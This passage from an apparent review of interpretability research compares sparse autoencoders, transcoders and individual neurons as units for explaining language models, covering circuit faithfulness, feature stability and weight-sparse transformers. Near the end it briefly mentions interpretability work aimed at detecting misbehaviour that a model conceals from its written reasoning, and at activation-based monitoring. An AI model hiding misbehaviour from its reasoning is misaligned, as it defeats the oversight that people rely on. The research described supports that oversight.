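In the earlier example, three concepts share two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If an SAE reads and writes along these directions and all its constants are zero, it rebuilds x exactly when only one concept is present, because ReLU removes the negative values for the other two. If the first two concepts are both present with strength 1, x is (0.5, 0.87) and the activations are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The SAE has found the right features, but it rebuilds x as (0.25, 0.43), half its true length.

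A *transcoder* has the same two steps but a different target. It reads the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

MLP(x) ≈ W_dec f + b_dec

An SAE therefore describes a vector. A transcoder replaces the calculation done by a layer of neurons with one done by its own features, and the formula for a neuron's contribution to a logit also applies to these features.

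*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that in automated tests from 2025, learned features were easier to interpret than neurons, and transcoder features were easier than SAE features.

### The costs of learned features

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several drawbacks of learned features. Reconstruction is never perfect, so an analysis that uses them has an uninterpretable error term. Features can also *split*. A small SAE might have one feature for birds, while a larger SAE might have separate features for parrots, gulls and owls. In *absorption*, a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. The "bird" feature might stay inactive on parrots because the "parrot" feature already writes the bird direction, so the name "bird" would fail on parrots.

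Learned features also change from one training run to the next. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights, and looked for features that read and wrote nearly the same directions in both runs. About 9,800 features recurred when each transcoder had 32,000, but only 22,000, or about 2%, recurred when each had a million. Neurons don't have this problem because they are part of the model itself.

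Even perfect features would not make the weights between them easy to interpret. Turner, Wu and Batson (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026) explain that features in different layers are connected through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than features. Two features that never occur together can therefore have a large weight between them, even though the model doesn't use that connection.

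### Naming, reconstruction and faithfulness

A set of units can be easy to name, reconstruct the activations accurately or preserve the model's outputs, and doing one of these well doesn't guarantee the others. Suppose an MLP block outputs (10, 1) and later layers use only the second number. Approximating the output as (7, 1) leaves the prediction unchanged despite a squared error of 9, while (10, 0) has a squared error of only 1 but loses the number that later layers use. Squared error also doesn't measure how easy the units are to name.

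Researchers usually train SAEs and transcoders for sparsity and reconstruction, hoping that the features will also be nameable and faithful. Comparing these features with neurons requires separate tests of nameability and faithfulness.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues tested faithfulness by looking for *circuits*, small sets of units that carry out a task. Their main task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should give "does" a higher probability than "do". They measured the difference m between the logits of the right and wrong verbs.

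To test a circuit, they fixed every unit outside it at its average activation and computed

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m for the whole model − m with nothing)

"Nothing" means that every unit is at its average. *Completeness* uses the same formula, but sets the circuit's units to their averages and leaves the others alone. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 4 for the whole model and 0 with nothing. If m is 3.6 for the circuit alone and 0.4 for the rest of the model, the faithfulness is 0.9 and the completeness is 0.1. Completeness detects backup units, which a test of the circuit alone would miss.

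Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are by using the MLP block's output, which has no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues used the MLP activations, which do have one, and got circuits about 100 times smaller.

Those circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features because of the method used to choose units. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients in steps, much as CODEC does, and can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which treats the attention weights, the normalisation factor and part of each nonlinearity as constants for a given input. It scores each unit by multiplying a single gradient by the change in the unit's activation. With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons were almost perfectly faithful and complete, matching SAE feature circuits of similar size. The researchers used this simplified version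 of the model only to choose the neurons, and tested the circuits on the original.

This shows that a few neurons can account for a narrow behaviour, but it does not test their names. The researchers examined names in a second task, with questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method found 257 important neurons for this question. They picked 23 with especially meaningful automatically generated descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a suitable factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model output the capital of another state.

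One neuron in the "say a capital" group has the description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". For most of 50 questions about state capitals, changing this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. The description covers only the neuron's inputs, while the group's name describes its effect.

The researchers chose the 23 neurons because of their descriptions, so the example doesn't show how many of the other 234 have useful names. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

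### Learned features that are neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski noticed that transcoders and neurons often produced similar circuits, and compared the two directly. The models they studied have gated neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, so they treated each neuron as two units, one for each sign. They defined a *neuron feature* as a transcoder feature whose read and write directions both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's residual stream, which has 2,560 dimensions, typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value.

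They examined 13 public transcoders. The table shows some of the results two-thirds of the way through each model.

| Model | Neuron features as a share of all features | Share of all feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.0% | 38.0% |

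In most of these transcoders, neuron features make up over half of the activations in late layers, although they are a minority of the features. They are rare in early layers. Their share of activations also depends on how the transcoder was built. In the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained with 32,000 to a million features on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, their share was 13% to 25%.

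Neuron features also make up a large share of the features that transcoders learn reliably. Of the 9,800 features that appeared in both of the two smallest transcoders, 7,600 were neuron features. For transcoders with a million features, the proportion was just under half.

To see which features reflect the MLP's calculation, the researchers compared *Jacobians*, tables of how fast each output number changes with each input number. The similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. It was the same with the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 with all the other features together. The test covers only small changes to the input, so the other features could still matter for larger ones.

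Shabalin and Piotrowski tested larger changes in a case study of arithmetic. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. They found neuron features for these neurons in public transcoders, and when they removed those features' contributions, accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%.

A neuron feature is therefore very close to a neuron, though in one layer of Gemma 3 4B the typical neuron feature was active only about a third as often as its neuron. These features are easier to name, perhaps partly because the transcoder leaves out the neuron's weaker activations.

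### Better outputs, worse reconstruction

Setting weak activations to zero is a simpler way to ignore them. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons for each token, between 32 and 128 per layer, and compared the result with transcoders on two measures. The *fraction of variance unexplained* measures the error in rebuilding the MLP's output. The *KL divergence* measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move from the original ones, and is 0 if they stay the same.

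Without correction, the pruned neurons did badly on both measures. On Gemma 3 4B, the unexplained fraction was above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output. The researchers then trained one linear map per layer to correct the pruned output. This brought the model's predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders did, but the reconstruction was still worse than with transcoders. This held across the models they tested, so some of what transcoders reconstruct seems to have little effect on the model's output.

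Some of the neurons' advantage may come from training, because the researchers trained the correction to reduce both errors, including the KL divergence, and describe no such extra training for the transcoders. The correction's linear map W also changes each neuron's write vector from v to Wv, so a list of promoted tokens computed from v may no longer be accurate.

Adding a second linear map, from the layer's input straight to its output, made the pruned neurons better than transcoders at reconstruction too. But what this map adds to the output doesn't pass through any neuron, so no neuron's name explains it.

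Graphs that trace a prediction back through the units can also be compared by their *replacement score*. At practical sizes, graphs built from Gemma Scope, Google's public transcoders, scored higher than graphs built from neurons, but graphs built from other transcoders did not.

### Which units are easier to name?

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested whether the texts that activate a unit have something recognisable in common. They gave a language model ten excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then had it choose which unit a new excerpt belonged to. The model was about as accurate for neurons as for transcoder features when all the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably less accurate for neurons when they came from the whole range. The test uses no names, and it is lenient because the model only has to tell two units apart. Still, the results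 suggest that a short name can fit a neuron's strong activations and fail on its weaker ones.

Transcoders had a clear advantage for very specific concepts. The researchers took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and for each pair found the single unit in the first six layers that best distinguished texts containing the pair from texts containing only one of its words. Then they checked whether the text that most strongly activated this unit contained the pair.

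| Model | Units | Strongest text contains the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma Scope transcoder | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | standard transcoder | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Matryoshka transcoder | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | neurons in its experts | 20.1% |

A Matryoshka transcoder is also trained to work when only some of its features are available. The standard transcoder for Qwen distinguished the pairs about as well, but the text that activated its features most strongly almost never contained the pair. The result for Gemma Scope therefore doesn't hold for transcoders in general.

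A successful probe also doesn't justify naming a neuron. In Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron in a layer distinguished the pairs with an average AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, but none of the neurons chosen for the 1,500 pairs responded most strongly to its pair. On 113 more general tasks, such as detecting sentiment or toxicity, single neurons did better than single transcoder features in all nine comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.07 in AUC, but for the same reason this doesn't make "toxicity" a good name for a neuron.

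Transcoders can also separate the meanings of a polysemantic neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it uses three neurons that each also respond to other things. The transcoder has features that combine two to four neurons and respond only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the model itself represents such features.

### Newer evidence for naming neurons

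Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, make a stronger case for neurons in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLP blocks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence at activations in the top or bottom 3% of their range.

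In ResNet-50, by contrast, Oikarinen and Weng found that most of a neuron's effect came from weaker activations. If strong activations matter more in modern language models, a name based on those activations leaves out less of the neuron's effect.

Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's activations by which other neurons caused them and which used them. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in several ways. In one test, a judge used a description to distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this test easy, and even a description that is much too broad could pass.

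In a more demanding test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values that a language model predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing those activations, so the descriptions contain much of the information that later layers use. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no causal effect behind the descriptions of GPT-2's neurons. The two studies used different models, descriptions and tests, so it isn't clear which difference explains the contrast.

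Cammarata, also at Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of units in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. He presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on what counts as one job. For example, during training one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". He regards this as one concept that grew, but someone who didn't know the history might reasonably count two. "iy" would also be a bad name for a neuron that responds to "do it yourself".

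In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons for practical use based on both the texts that activate them and what they add to the output. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods. They usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than keyword searches.

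On this evidence, neurons are a sensible first choice in the later layers of recent language models, particularly for explaining outputs. Learned features are more useful in early layers and for narrow concepts that no neuron tracks, but a researcher should check that the same features appear when training is repeated.

### Training models to be readable

Another option is to train a model whose own neurons are easier to name. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream.

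In these models, the smallest circuits that could do each of 20 simple tasks had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit's units severely impaired performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. A person can name the units in this circuit and follow the weights from input to output.

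Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, and it did. This is strong evidence for their explanation, because the mistake was otherwise unexpected.

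Gao and colleagues hand-picked the circuits they studied for their apparent simplicity. Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and the researchers think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. A possible workaround is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate between their activations, but results so far are preliminary.

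### Moving away from complete explanations

Some researchers now put less effort into naming every part of a model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components. The team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its written reasoning. Lindsey says a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to produce. Turning activations into text has worked well enough that Anthropic uses it in monitoring, though not as the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

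In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) turn activations into text without naming single units. One language model describes a whole activation vector in words, and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers had to check their findings with other methods.
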